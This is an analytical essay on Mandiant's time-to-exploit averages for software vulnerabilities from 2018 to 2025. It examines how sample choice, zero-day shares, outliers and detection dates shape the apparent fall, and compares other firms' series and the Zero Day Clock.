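# Mandiant's Figures on How Quickly Software Vulnerabilities Are Exploited, 2018–2023

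## What Mandiant measured and what it found

Time-to-exploit (TTE) measures how quickly attackers exploit software flaws. Mandiant, a security firm that is now part of Google Cloud, calculates it as the average time from the day a software maker releases a fix for a flaw to the day of the first known attack using that flaw. The average was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. Information Security Buzz, a trade news site, listed all four figures in October 2024, when Mandiant published the last of them.

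Security managers and, more recently, people writing about AI and cyber attack have drawn strong conclusions from the fall in average time to exploitation from two months to under a week. How well the fall supports those conclusions depends a good deal on what went into the averages.

### From discovery to first attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make it do something its owner does not allow, such as run the attacker's commands. It may go unnoticed for years before the vendor, an outside researcher or an attacker finds it. A researcher usually tells the vendor privately, so that the vendor can prepare a patch, an update that removes the flaw, before anyone else hears of it. Disclosure is when the vulnerability becomes publicly known. The vulnerability also gets a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2023-27997, in which the first number is a year.

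*Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), Mandiant's analysis of attacks in 2018 and 2019, found that vendors released the patch on the day of disclosure in 59% of cases. The average gap between disclosure and patch was about nine days, but a few slow cases pushed that average up. For example, a flaw in Microsoft Windows, CVE-2019-0863, became public in December 2018, and Microsoft did not patch it until May 2019.

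A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. It can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. They then need an exploit, which is code or a technique that makes use of the vulnerability. Security researchers also write exploits for testing and demonstration, so the field calls a vulnerability "exploited in the wild" only when someone has used it in a real attack.

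Mandiant calls an exploited vulnerability a zero-day if the first known attack came before a patch was available, and an n-day if it came after. Zero-days exclude "end-of-life technologies", meaning products their makers no longer support, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, posted by Google community manager matthewnichols (2024). Many people use "zero-day" more narrowly, for a flaw the vendor does not yet know about. Under Mandiant's definition, a flaw that has been public for weeks can still be a zero-day if it is first exploited while the vendor is working on a fix.

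Attackers can exploit a flaw for months before a patch is released. CVE-2022-41328 is a flaw in FortiOS, the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls. Attackers were exploiting it by the middle of 2022, according to *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way*, Mandiant's review of that year's zero-days (Sadowski and Charrier, 2023). Fortinet released its patch on 7 March 2023 (Recorded Future, 2023), roughly eight months later, which makes the flaw a zero-day. If the first known attack had come on 8 March 2023, a day after the patch, the flaw would have been an n-day.

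### What the clock measures

Mandiant defines TTE as the average time taken to exploit a vulnerability before or after the release of a patch. Written out, for a cohort (the set of vulnerabilities that one analysis averages over) of *n* vulnerabilities:

TTE = [(e₁ − p₁) + (e₂ − p₂) + … + (eₙ − pₙ)] / n

Here *p* is the date of a vulnerability's patch and *e* is the date of its first known exploitation. An n-day adds a positive number of days to the sum and a zero-day adds a negative number. The negative values are easy to miss when the average is above zero, but Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean of −7 days, which is only possible if attacks before the patch count as negative.

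Suppose attackers first exploit the four vulnerabilities in a cohort 40 days after the patch, 10 days after it, 5 days before it and 25 days before it. The TTE is the average, 5 days. Yet attackers exploited two of the vulnerabilities before a patch was available, and administrators had more than five days to patch the other two.

A TTE of five days is not a deadline, though commentators often treated it as one. In SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, Patrick Tiquet of the software firm Keeper Security warned that what once took a month to patch "now requires action within just five days". The headline also wrongly applies the figure to zero-days alone. Five days is the average for zero-days and n-days together, and for a zero-day, as Mandiant uses the word, the time to exploit is always negative.

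Press accounts also tend to count from the wrong date, using the vulnerability's disclosure instead of its patch. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a digest on a research community's website, describes the measure as the time to exploit vulnerabilities "before or after their public disclosure", and CPO Magazine also counted from disclosure. The 59% figure from 2018–19 suggests that this makes no difference for most vulnerabilities, but for the rest it can change the interval's sign. If a flaw becomes public on 1 March, is attacked on 11 March and is patched on 31 March, the attack comes 10 days after disclosure but 20 days before the patch.

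### The three analyses

Metrick and colleagues published their post in April 2020, when Mandiant still belonged to the security company FireEye. They looked at 60 vulnerabilities "either exploited or assigned a CVE number" between the first quarter of 2018 and the third quarter of 2019. A vulnerability could therefore qualify by the date of the attack alone, however old it was. For example, CVE-2010-1871 was included because Mandiant's researchers recorded its first exploitation in 2019, many years after its patch was released.

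The April 2020 post charts the gap for each vulnerability but gives no average, so the 63-day figure must come from elsewhere. Its earliest source seems to be Mandiant's next analysis, which Onapsis' *More Aggressive Time-to-Exploit Vulnerability Trends Affect Oracle and SAP Security Too* dates to 28 September (2023). The SoS-VO digest, which summarizes a news report on that analysis, gives both the 63-day and the 44-day averages as earlier results. The 63-day average presumably describes the same 60 vulnerabilities, although that sample stopped in September 2019 and the label "2018–19" runs to December. Help Net Security's later article *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 63 days as the figure for 2018 alone.

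The September 2023 analysis covered 246 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021 and 2022 that Mandiant tracked as exploited in the wild. Their average time to exploitation was 32 days. Mandiant selected vulnerabilities by disclosure date, so a flaw disclosed before 2021 but first exploited in 2022 would not have been included.

Casey Charrier and Robert Weiner followed that rule in "How Low Can You Go?", which Mandiant published in October 2024. They studied the 138 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 that Mandiant tracked as exploited. After excluding some outliers, they found an average time to exploitation of 5 days.

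The remaining figure, 44 days, is for 2020 to early 2021. None of the three analyses is about that period, so the figure comes without a sample size. The period also overlaps with the next one in the first months of 2021.

| Period | Average TTE | Analysis | Sample | Zero-day share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | Metrick and colleagues, April 2020 (average published later) | 60 vulnerabilities exploited or assigned a CVE, Q1 2018 to Q3 2019 | 58% |
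| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | None of its own | Unknown | About 60% (for 2020–22 as a whole) |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | Mandiant, September 2023 | 246 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021–22 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | Charrier and Weiner, October 2024 | 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 | 70% |

These averages cover only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which are a minority. TTE measures how quickly attackers exploit a flaw when they do exploit it, not how likely they are to do so. Even among the 2023 vulnerabilities with a published exploit or proof of concept (code that demonstrates the flaw), Mandiant knew of no real attack on 72%, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

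### How Mandiant dates an attack

Patch dates are easy to find because vendors announce them. The date of the first attack is much harder to find because attackers do not publish it, victims may not notice the attack for months, and an investigator who works out the date may have reasons to keep it private.

Mandiant uses the date of the first reported exploitation. In 2020 Metrick and colleagues relied on the first report that tied an attack to a specific date. They called the results "conservative estimates" because the true first date often stays private and some attacks happen before anyone is looking for them. Charrier and Weiner used the same approach in 2024 and explained that when a source gave only a vague date for the first attack, such as "mid-July" or "Q2 2023", they assumed the latest plausible date.

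That assumption can greatly change the measured gap for a single vulnerability. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on 15 May 2023, and a report places the first attack somewhere in the second quarter. The latest plausible date is 30 June, so Mandiant would count the vulnerability as an n-day with a gap of 46 days. If the attack took place on 3 April, the true gap was −42 days and the vulnerability was a zero-day. The rule therefore tends to make TTE too long and the share of zero-days too low, which is why Charrier and Weiner write that actual times to exploit are "almost certainly earlier" than their data suggest.

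It is fair to call each average "conservative", but the word applies less clearly to the fall from one average to the next. If first attacks were reported late by the same amount in 2018 and 2023, the delay would not affect the size of the fall. If investigators got better at finding early attacks over those five years, some of the measured fall would come from better detection rather than faster attacks.

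### The share of zero-days

Metrick and colleagues reported that attackers first exploited 42% of their 60 vulnerabilities after a patch was out. The other 58%, or about 35 vulnerabilities, were zero-days. The zero-day share was 62% for 2021–22 and 70%, or 97 of 138, for 2023, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. MSSP Alert's *Zero-Days Account for Most Exploited Bugs in 2023* rounds the earlier split to four n-days for every six zero-days and applies it to 2020 through 2022. Zero-days were already the majority when the series began, and their share rose only modestly compared with the drop in the average time to exploit.

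Zero-days made up 62% of the 2021–22 cohort, which works out to about 153 zero-days and 93 n-days, or roughly 76 and 47 a year. The 2023 cohort had 97 zero-days and 41 n-days. The zero-day share rose mostly because there were more zero-days, though n-days also declined slightly.

The yearly count of exploited zero-days fell before it rose. In their yearly reviews, which count zero-days by when the attacks took place, Sadowski and Charrier found 81 for 2021 and 55 for 2022, a dip hidden by the two-year cohort. In *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, Stone and Sadowski (2024) counted 97 for 2023, the same as Charrier and Weiner's number and over 50% more than in 2022. But their review, the first that Mandiant produced jointly with Google's Threat Analysis Group, put the 2021 total at 106. That is 25 more than Mandiant alone had found, which gives some idea of how much these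 totals depend on who is counting. According to MSSP Alert, Mandiant attributed the higher share of zero-days in 2023 partly to more zero-day attacks and partly to better detection.

The share of zero-days also affects the average, because each zero-day counts as a negative number. A cohort with more zero-days will tend to have a lower TTE even if attackers take as long as before to exploit patched flaws. Help Net Security gave this as one of two reasons for the drop to five days. The other was that attackers had also become quicker to exploit n-days.

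## The case that attackers have become much faster

N-days are the best evidence for a change in attackers' speed, because the patch's release gives a public date to measure from. Attackers exploited five of the 41 n-days in the 2023 cohort (12%) within a day of the patch, 12 (29%) within a week and 56% within a month, according to Cyber Security News' *90+ Zero-Days, 40+ N-Days Exploited In The Wild*. Only two went more than six months without a known attack. An organization that took a month to install each update would still have been vulnerable to more than half of these flaws when the first attacks came.

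CPO Magazine reported that in earlier cohorts, at least 25% of exploited vulnerabilities (presumably n-days) had no known attack until more than six months after disclosure. In 2023 the share was two in 41, or about 5%. This drop is the strongest evidence in Mandiant's data that attackers now exploit patched flaws sooner.

Some of that drop may come from how Mandiant chose its samples. It published the 2023 analysis in October 2024, when attackers had had only about ten months to exploit a flaw disclosed in December 2023. The 2018–19 set, by contrast, included flaws whose patches were many years old.

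### The first month after a patch

The early part of the distribution seems to have changed much less. For 2018 and 2019, Metrick and colleagues reported that attackers exploited 12% of vulnerabilities within a week of the patch and another 15% between a week and a month after it. These look like shares of all 60 vulnerabilities, because they add up to 27% and the same post puts "more than a quarter" of the set within the first month. N-days made up 42% of the set, so about 29% of n-days were first exploited within a week and about 64% within a month.

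| Time from patch to first known attack | 2018–19 (about 25 n-days) | 2023 (41 n-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 2 flaws, "within hours" | 5 flaws (12%) |
| Within a week | About 29% | 29% |
| Within a month | About 64% | 56% |

If that is right, attackers were no quicker in the first month after a patch in 2023 than five years earlier, and the average fell because there were fewer very late first attacks. The samples are small, so the gap between 64% and 56% is only two or three flaws. If the 12% and 15% were shares of n-days alone, the first-week share would have more than doubled, from 12% to 29%, and the case for faster attackers would be much stronger. The wording of the post makes that reading less likely.

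As early as 2020, Metrick and colleagues described the window between patch and attack as "often only hours or a few days." According to SoS-VO, the first attack on a patched flaw in the 2021–22 cohort was also likely to come within a month of the patch.

### Two flaws from 2023

Mandiant used two n-days to show how much the timing varies. CVE-2023-28121 is a flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a payment plugin for WordPress sites. Mandiant knew of no attacks for three months after its disclosure. Attacks began ten days after someone published a proof of concept, according to Digitpatrox's *70% of exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 were zero-days*. Cyber Security News reported that there were 1.3 million attacks a day within three days of the release of a "weaponized" exploit, one ready for use in attacks.

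The other flaw, CVE-2023-27997, is in the part of Fortinet's FortiOS that handles remote connections. It became public on 11 June 2023. By 16 June anyone could download proof-of-concept code, scanners for finding vulnerable machines and weaponized exploits. Yet the first attack in Mandiant's timeline came on 12 September, 93 days after disclosure and 88 days after the exploits appeared.

Attackers took about three months after disclosure to exploit each flaw. Once a usable exploit existed, however, they took about three days to exploit the WooCommerce flaw and 88 days to exploit the FortiOS one. Time-to-exploit (TTE) is measured from the patch, so it would not show most of this difference.

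Mandiant attributes this to differences in how hard the flaws were to exploit and how valuable they were to an attacker. The WooCommerce flaw was simple to exploit, so opportunistic criminals could automate the attack and run it against huge numbers of sites. The FortiOS flaw required more skill, and the targeted systems usually had protections that made an exploit less reliable. Help Net Security explained that skilled and persistent attackers may still think such a flaw worth the effort, because it can give them control of privileged systems inside a large organization's network, but that they usually need time.

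Mandiant found no consistent correlation between the release of exploit code and the start of attacks. In 2023, according to Digitpatrox, 75% of exploits became public before the first known attack and 25% afterwards. Media coverage did not reliably predict exploitation either, since 58% of the 2023 vulnerabilities that received it had no known exploitation.

The WooCommerce attackers were fast, but attackers were already using published exploits within days in 2018. Metrick and colleagues listed nine vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 that were possibly attacked within two days of exploit or proof-of-concept code being published. The gap was one day for three of them, in the file archiver WinRAR, the website software Drupal and a Cisco security appliance.

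### Averages below zero

Mandiant's average has continued to fall since 2023, to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's account of *M-Trends 2026*. Google's announcement of the report, by Kutscher, gives the 2025 estimate but no value for 2024.

The average is below zero when the total number of days by which zero-day attacks preceded their patches exceeds the total by which n-day attacks followed theirs. This can happen even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit seven of ten vulnerabilities 10 days after the patch, and the other three 20, 30 and 90 days before it. The total is 70 − 140 = −70 days, so the average is −7, even though administrators had ten days to patch seven of the ten flaws.

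Most of the vulnerabilities in Mandiant's real cohorts were zero-days, even in 2018–19, when the average was 63 days. Zero-days made up 58% of that cohort, so the median was below zero from the start. Mandiant's figure is a mean, but *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) takes a negative value to mean that the median exploited vulnerability was attacked before its patch, and describes the crossing of zero as the moment when "the defender's grace period inverts".

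Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and saw a trend toward stabilization. A simple rise in the number of zero-days therefore does not explain the latest drop in the average. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a summary for executives, nevertheless puts the falling average under the heading "Zero-day exploitation is accelerating". The average may have fallen because attackers exploited fewer n-days, which would make zero-days a larger share of exploited flaws, or because they exploited n-days sooner, or both.

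Another possibility is that attackers used zero-days for longer before a patch came out. A zero-day that attackers use for eight months before the patch, like the FortiOS flaw CVE-2022-41328, pulls the average down far more than one they use for a week. Such a long lead shows that the attackers found the flaw early and that nobody stopped them for a long time, but not that they worked faster. Kutscher reported that the median time attackers spent inside a network before anyone detected them rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and that it was 122 days for espionage cases. This is only indirect evidence that attackers used zero-days for longer before a patch.

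Someone arguing that attackers have become faster can reply that finding a flaw before the vendor does is a kind of speed, and the kind that matters most to a defender, because no patching schedule can stop an attack that comes before the patch. This seems a fair reason to count zero-days, but counting them makes the average a measure of defenders' exposure as much as of attackers' speed.

Patching still helps after a zero-day attack, because other attackers tend to exploit the same flaw later. At least two groups exploited CVE-2025-53770, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, as a zero-day in 2025. Three more used it after Microsoft released patches in late July, according to Help Net Security. Time-to-exploit (TTE) counts the flaw once, as a negative number, even though most of the known groups used it after the patch.

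### Counts by other firms

Several other security companies measure something similar, but they count from different starting points and choose their vulnerabilities differently. Their figures can therefore support Mandiant's trend, but they can't be added to its series.

The best independent evidence of acceleration comes from Rapid7 (2023), which studied 50 notable vulnerabilities from 2022. Attackers exploited 56% of them within a week of disclosure, a relative increase of 12% from 2021 (when the share was about 50%) and 87% from 2020 (about 30%). The median time to exploitation in 2022 was one day.

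The *2022 Vulnerability Intelligence Report*, by Condon, Bowes and Galinkin, contains the full dataset. They favored flaws likely to affect many organizations, and five of the 50 had no known exploitation. Of the 28 flaws that attackers exploited within a week, 20 have a time of zero days, and nearly all of those are labeled as zero-days. Only the other eight were newly disclosed flaws that attackers then began using within the week. Those eight are about a third of the 25 exploited flaws with a time above zero or an unknown one, close to Mandiant's 29% for n-days in 2023. The median is also as low as one day largely because of the 20 zeros, which make up almost half of the flaws with a known date.

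An increase in zero-days may not explain the whole rise in Rapid7's figures. Among widely exploited flaws, the share that began as zero-days fell from 52% in 2021 to 43% in 2022, while the share of the whole dataset exploited within the first week rose. This suggests that attackers were exploiting the other flaws faster, although the two percentages cover different groups.

Rapid7's later work points more to attackers staying fast than to their getting steadily faster. The median time from disclosure to attack was under ten days in every one of the firm's yearly datasets, according to its *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024), so the median had little room to fall.

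The firewall maker Fortinet put the average time from public disclosure to exploitation at 4.76 days for the second half of 2023. This is very close to Mandiant's five days, but the match is partly luck because Mandiant counts from the patch. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, found that 28.96% of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 were used by attackers on or before the day the CVE was published. That is well under half of Mandiant's 70% zero-day share for 2023, which shows how much such figures depend on the choice of flaws and the starting date. The Fortinet and VulnCheck figures both indicate a high level of early exploitation, but they don't show acceleration without earlier figures to compare them with.

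More recent figures do show a change over time, though not quite in the speed of attack. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measured the time from a vulnerability's publication to its appearance in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Between 2024 and 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. The fall in the median is useful evidence because a few very late cases cannot produce it. But the interval ends when CISA lists a flaw, which can happen well after the first attack, so faster work at CISA would also shorten it.

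The same Rapid7 document reports that the number of newly disclosed high-severity and critical vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Attackers can exploit twice as many flaws without exploiting any of them sooner. The document also lists seven exploited vulnerabilities for 2022, whereas Condon and colleagues had 45 in their dataset for that year, so Rapid7 must have used a much narrower rule for counting them in the newer series.

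On 18 August 2026, Rapid7 (2026) announced that newly exploited vulnerabilities had "jumped from 8% to 40%" in the second quarter. In a post published the same day, Rapid7's *New Report* (2026), the company argued that the gap between disclosure and exploitation was closing. Both figures are shares, however, so they do not measure how many days attackers took.

Some criminal groups specialize in breaking into networks and then hand the access to another group, which may install ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. This is Mandiant's clearest sign of acceleration, though it is unrelated to patches. The handover became faster because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so a defender who catches the intrusion an hour later may already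 be facing both groups.

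## The case that the average exaggerates the change

Mandiant's average fell from 63 days to 5, but this does not necessarily mean that attackers became twelve times faster. A few very old flaws in the first sample could have raised the 63-day figure. Mandiant also changed which flaws it counted, zero-days became a larger share of them, and investigators may have got better at finding early attacks.

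### Very late first attacks

One flaw that attackers ignored for years can affect a mean more than dozens that they exploited within a week. The 2018–19 sample contained at least one such flaw, CVE-2010-1871, whose first recorded attack was in 2019. If its patch dates from 2010, the year in its CVE number, the gap between patch and attack was about 3,200 days. That gap alone would add about 53 days to the average for 60 vulnerabilities, so the other 59 would account for only about ten of the 63 days.

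Metrick and colleagues named a second flaw of this kind, CVE-2012-0874, also first seen in an attack in 2019. If its patch was six years old by then, it would add another 37 days to the average. Together the two flaws would contribute 90 days, more than the 63-day average itself. The average could still be 63 days, but only if zero-day attacks preceded their patches by at least a month and a half on average. It is unknown whether the 63-day figure includes either flaw.

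The treatment of outliers also matters for the 2023 average of five days, which Charrier and Weiner calculated after excluding some. In a cohort of 138, removing a single flaw with a gap of 600 days would lower the mean by more than four days, almost as much as the published average. If Mandiant kept the outliers in 2018–19 and dropped them in 2023, part of the fall is due to the change in method.

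Data of this kind are often badly skewed. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 vulnerabilities and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. The median time to publication of the code was two days, and the mean was 91. The paper timed the release of code, not attacks, but a minority of very late attacks can likewise pull the mean up to three months when the typical case takes two days. If that minority shrinks, the mean falls sharply but the typical time stays the same.

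*The Flaw of Averages in Averaging Flaws* (Baker, 2021), written for the security company Kenna, used medians for this reason to lay out the life of 473 exploited vulnerabilities. Even the medians were a poor guide. The most common order of events such as the patch, the release of exploit code and the first attack applied to only 16% of the vulnerabilities. In the typical timeline, exploit code was released a month after the patch, but a team that relied on having that month would have been too late two-thirds of the time.

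Medians of Mandiant's data would probably show little or no acceleration. In both 2018–19 and 2023, attackers first exploited the median flaw before its patch was released. Among n-days alone, the median first exploitation came between a week and a month after the patch in both periods, if the more likely reading of the 2018–19 percentages is correct.

Defenders of the trend can answer that the late attacks were real. If attackers used to leave many patched flaws alone for over six months and now rarely do, organizations that patch slowly are more exposed than before, even if the median hasn't moved. Extreme values also don't distort some of the supporting evidence. Rapid7 (2023) reported a rising share of flaws exploited within a week, and a gap of 3,000 days affects that share no more than a gap of eight days does.

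### Which flaws each analysis admitted

Even without two old flaws, Mandiant's samples would not be comparable. The 2018–19 sample could include flaws of any age, whereas the later ones included only newly disclosed flaws and could count only attacks that came to light before publication. A flaw disclosed in January 2021 had at most 33 months for a first attack on it to come to light, and one disclosed in January 2023 had about 21, so a gap of 3,200 days could not appear in either cohort, however slow attackers were.

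The effect can be large. Suppose attackers first exploit ten patched flaws after 5, 10, 20, 30, 60, 90, 150, 400, 900 and 2,000 days. The mean is about 367 days. An analyst who stops looking after 450 days sees only the first eight attacks and reports a mean of 96 days, although the attackers are no faster. This is a form of right-censoring, in which observation ends before the slowest events have happened.

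The objection is strong against any comparison of the 63-day average with later ones. It is much weaker against the fall from 32 days to 5, because Mandiant chose both of those cohorts by disclosure date. Their observation periods still differ, averaging about 21 months for the 2021–22 cohort and about 15 for the 2023 cohort if disclosures were spread evenly. But every flaw in both cohorts was observed for at least nine months, so the difference affects only attacks that came more than nine months after disclosure. Counting only first attacks within, say, six months of the patch would make the averages for all the cohorts comparable.

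### Zero-days and n-days in one average

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident response center, CIRCL, object to averaging zero-days and n-days together at all. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, they argue that such a mean "mixes two populations" because the two kinds of flaw give intervals of opposite sign. They report separate medians instead.

Mandiant's zero-day shares allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in its average came from the growing share of zero-days. Suppose for simplicity that every zero-day counts as 0 days. N-days were 42% of the 2018–19 sample, so their mean was 63 / 0.42 = 150 days. In 2023 they were 30%, so their mean was 5 / 0.30 = 17 days. If the n-day mean had stayed at 150 days and only the share of zero-days had changed, the overall average would have fallen from 63 days to 0.30 × 150 = 45 days. The change in share therefore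 accounts for 18 of the 58 days by which the average fell, a little under a third.

Even that may overstate the effect of the change in share. If the n-day mean were 17 days and the n-day share were still the old 42%, the average would be 7 days, and moving to the new share would lower it by only two more days. The size of the effect depends on which change is calculated first, but something other than the share must account for most of the fall.

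Mandiant in fact counts zero-days as negative numbers, and the result shifts with the size of those numbers.

| Average value of a zero-day | N-day mean, 2018–19 | N-day mean, 2021–22 | N-day mean, 2023 | Overall average in 2023 if only the zero-day share had changed since 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 150 | 84 | 17 | 45 |
| −10 days | 164 | 101 | 40 | 42 |
| −30 days | 191 | 133 | 87 | 36 |

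The n-day mean falls in every row, by a factor of nine in the first and only about two in the last. So an increase in zero-days cannot explain the whole trend, but the size of the apparent speed-up among n-days depends heavily on what is assumed about zero-days.

The first row is probably wrong. Of the 41 n-days in 2023, attackers exploited 23 within a month of the patch, 16 between one month and six, and two later still. If the attacks were spread evenly through those periods, the n-day mean would be around 50 days, not 17. Zero-days would then have to average roughly −15 days to bring the overall figure down to five. (The excluded outliers make this inexact.)

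The second row also shows how much CVE-2010-1871 could affect the n-day mean. With zero-days at −10 days, the gaps for the 25 n-days of 2018–19 total about 4,130 days. If that flaw is among them, it accounts for 3,200 of those days, and the other 24 average 39 days, compared with 40 in 2023. On these assumptions, a single flaw accounts for the entire difference between the two n-day means. If Mandiant left the flaw out of the 63-day average, the difference is real and large.

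### Better detection

An attack enters the data only when somebody finds it. Digitpatrox reported that Google attributed part of the 2023 rise in the zero-day share to better detection. CPO Magazine concluded that the apparent spike might therefore be a more accurate picture of what had already been happening in earlier years.

Missed zero-days could have inflated the early averages. If attackers had exploited another 24 zero-days in 2018–19, each ten days before its patch, and nobody had noticed, adding them to the sample would raise the zero-day share from 58% to 70%, the same as in 2023, and lower the average from 63 days to 42. Better detection of zero-days could therefore account for the whole rise in their share, but the early average would still be far above five days.

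Finding an earlier attack on a flaw already in the sample can turn an n-day with a gap of several hundred days into a zero-day. Very long gaps are especially doubtful, because a flaw that attackers used undetected for years looks the same in the data as one they ignored. The first attack on CVE-2010-1871, for example, may have come before 2019. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average.

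Mistakes in dating exploitation can have effects just as large. In October 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. Among flaws recorded as patched after they were exploited, the median gap fell from 39.5 days to 10.6 once they fixed the error. Even in the corrected data, most of the dates are when a catalog listed the flaw as exploited, and only 875 of 3,756 are first-hand observations of an attack.

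Google's teams have also disagreed about how many zero-days there were. In *The ups and downs of 0-days*, Stone (2023) of Google's Threat Analysis Group counted 69 in 2021 and 41 in 2022, while Sadowski and Charrier at Mandiant counted 81 and 55. If the later joint total of 106 for 2021 is simply the two lists merged, only 44 flaws were on both lists, so each team had missed many that the other knew about.

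Some evidence suggests that better detection does not explain all of the change. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, reviewed the most frequently exploited vulnerabilities of 2023. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024), published on Schneier on Security, quotes their finding that a majority had begun as zero-days, up from less than half in 2022. Many investigators examine flaws this widely exploited, so early attacks on them are probably harder to miss. But the agencies still had to work out when the first attack happened, and they may have got better at that too.

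CPO Magazine reported that Mandiant also had data indicating that attackers were deliberately speeding up to get ahead of patching cycles. TechRadar's *Google warns attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days* likewise attributed the shorter time to defenders' faster patching, which forces attackers to hurry. That would be a real acceleration, but neither account quantifies it.

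### The Zero Day Clock

Since early 2026 many people have cited a different series, from a website called the Zero Day Clock, that shows a similarly steep fall from a far higher starting point. *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, lists the series' yearly averages.

| Year | Zero Day Clock | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
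| 2018 | 2.3 years | 63 days (2018–19) |
| 2021 | 10 months | 32 days (2021–22) |
| 2022 | 8.6 months | 32 days (2021–22) |
| 2023 | 4.2 months | 5 days |
| 2024 | 53 days | −1 day |
| 2025 | 21.5 days | −7 days |
| 2026 (part of the year) | −23 hours | Not yet published |

The 2018 figure, 2.3 years, is about 13 times Mandiant's 63 days, and the 2023 figure is about 25 times Mandiant's. The gaps are too large for the two series to be measuring the same thing.

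According to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, the Clock measures the time from a flaw's appearance in the US government's National Vulnerability Database to the first confirmed sign of exploitation. It averages each year's values after removing the highest and lowest 5%. It also drops any flaw exploited more than 180 days before publication, which would exclude a long-running zero-day like the FortiOS flaw CVE-2022-41328. An earlier description on the Zero Day Clock site used the first appearance of exploit code from any of its sources, rather than confirmed exploitation.

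Late record-keeping probably explains much of the 2.3 years. CISA opened its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities in November 2021, and the Clock can use the date a flaw was listed there as the date it was exploited. A flaw published in 2018 and dated this way gets a gap of almost three years or more, even if attackers used it the day after publication. CISA supplies only 7% of the Clock's dates, but VulnCheck, whose catalog and exploit database supply the other 93%, was also founded only in 2021, as jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) pointed out.

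That post is the most detailed published criticism of the Clock, and its author thinks the chart "shows more of a data skew than anything else". The author also objects that a CVE is often not published on the day the flaw became public, which can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day. The Clock had 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, a commercial database the author works on, had 89. The author has a stake in the comparison, but Flashpoint, the company behind VulnDB, has published a steep fall in its own averages, which TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* gave as 745 days in 2018 and 44 in 2025.

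Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, tried to check the Clock against the European Union's vulnerability database, using the date each flaw entered the catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. The median delay fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. The check is less independent than it sounds, because 99.8% of the records also appear in CISA's catalog, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges. The 202-day figure is also weak evidence, because most flaws published in 2021 came out before CISA's catalog existed and so could not have been listed promptly. The fall from 24 days to 5 is better evidence, since the catalog existed throughout both years.

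The Clock's negative average for 2026 leaves out many flaws published this year that will first be attacked later. Leaving them out can make the average negative, although Gerlach accepts only that it lowers the average and argues that it "cannot manufacture a negative one". Suppose attackers exploit two flaws 10 and 5 days before publication and two others 20 and 300 days after it. The final mean is about 76 days, but in the first week the data include only the first two flaws, and the mean is −7.5 days. The 2026 average may already have changed sign once. Mayoral-Vilches put it at roughly three hours on 1 July, from about 73 flaws, and by late August it was −23 hours.

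VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited, according to the security firm Penligent. The Clock's average for the same year is negative, even though most of the dates behind it come from VulnCheck. The figures probably differ because VulnCheck counted every flaw newly listed in those six months, whatever its age, while the Clock's 2026 average includes only flaws with a 2026 CVE number. Mandiant made a similar change in which flaws it counted between its 2018–19 sample and its later ones.

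## What the trend is taken to show about AI

Arguments about AI and hacking often depend on the offense–defense balance. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, defines this as the relative advantage of attacking over defending, particularly the ratio of resources each side needs to succeed. The balance varies with who is attacking whom and what each side wants.

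Whether faster attacks shift the balance toward attackers also depends on how quickly defenders patch. If attackers take 20 days to exploit a patched flaw and a company takes 30 days to install the patch, the company is exposed for 10 days. If attackers cut their time to 5 days and the company cuts its own to 10, the exposure falls to 5 days. Time-to-exploit (TTE) measures only the attackers' speed and leaves out both the defenders' speed and what either side spends.

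### One clause in *Tipping the Scales*

Withers uses Mandiant's work once. Withers writes that attackers typically need days or weeks to reverse-engineer a patch and develop an exploit, "although the time-to-exploit period has trended downward in recent years", and cites Charrier and Weiner's analysis of 2023 in a note. Withers gives none of Mandiant's averages and does not say that AI caused the decline.

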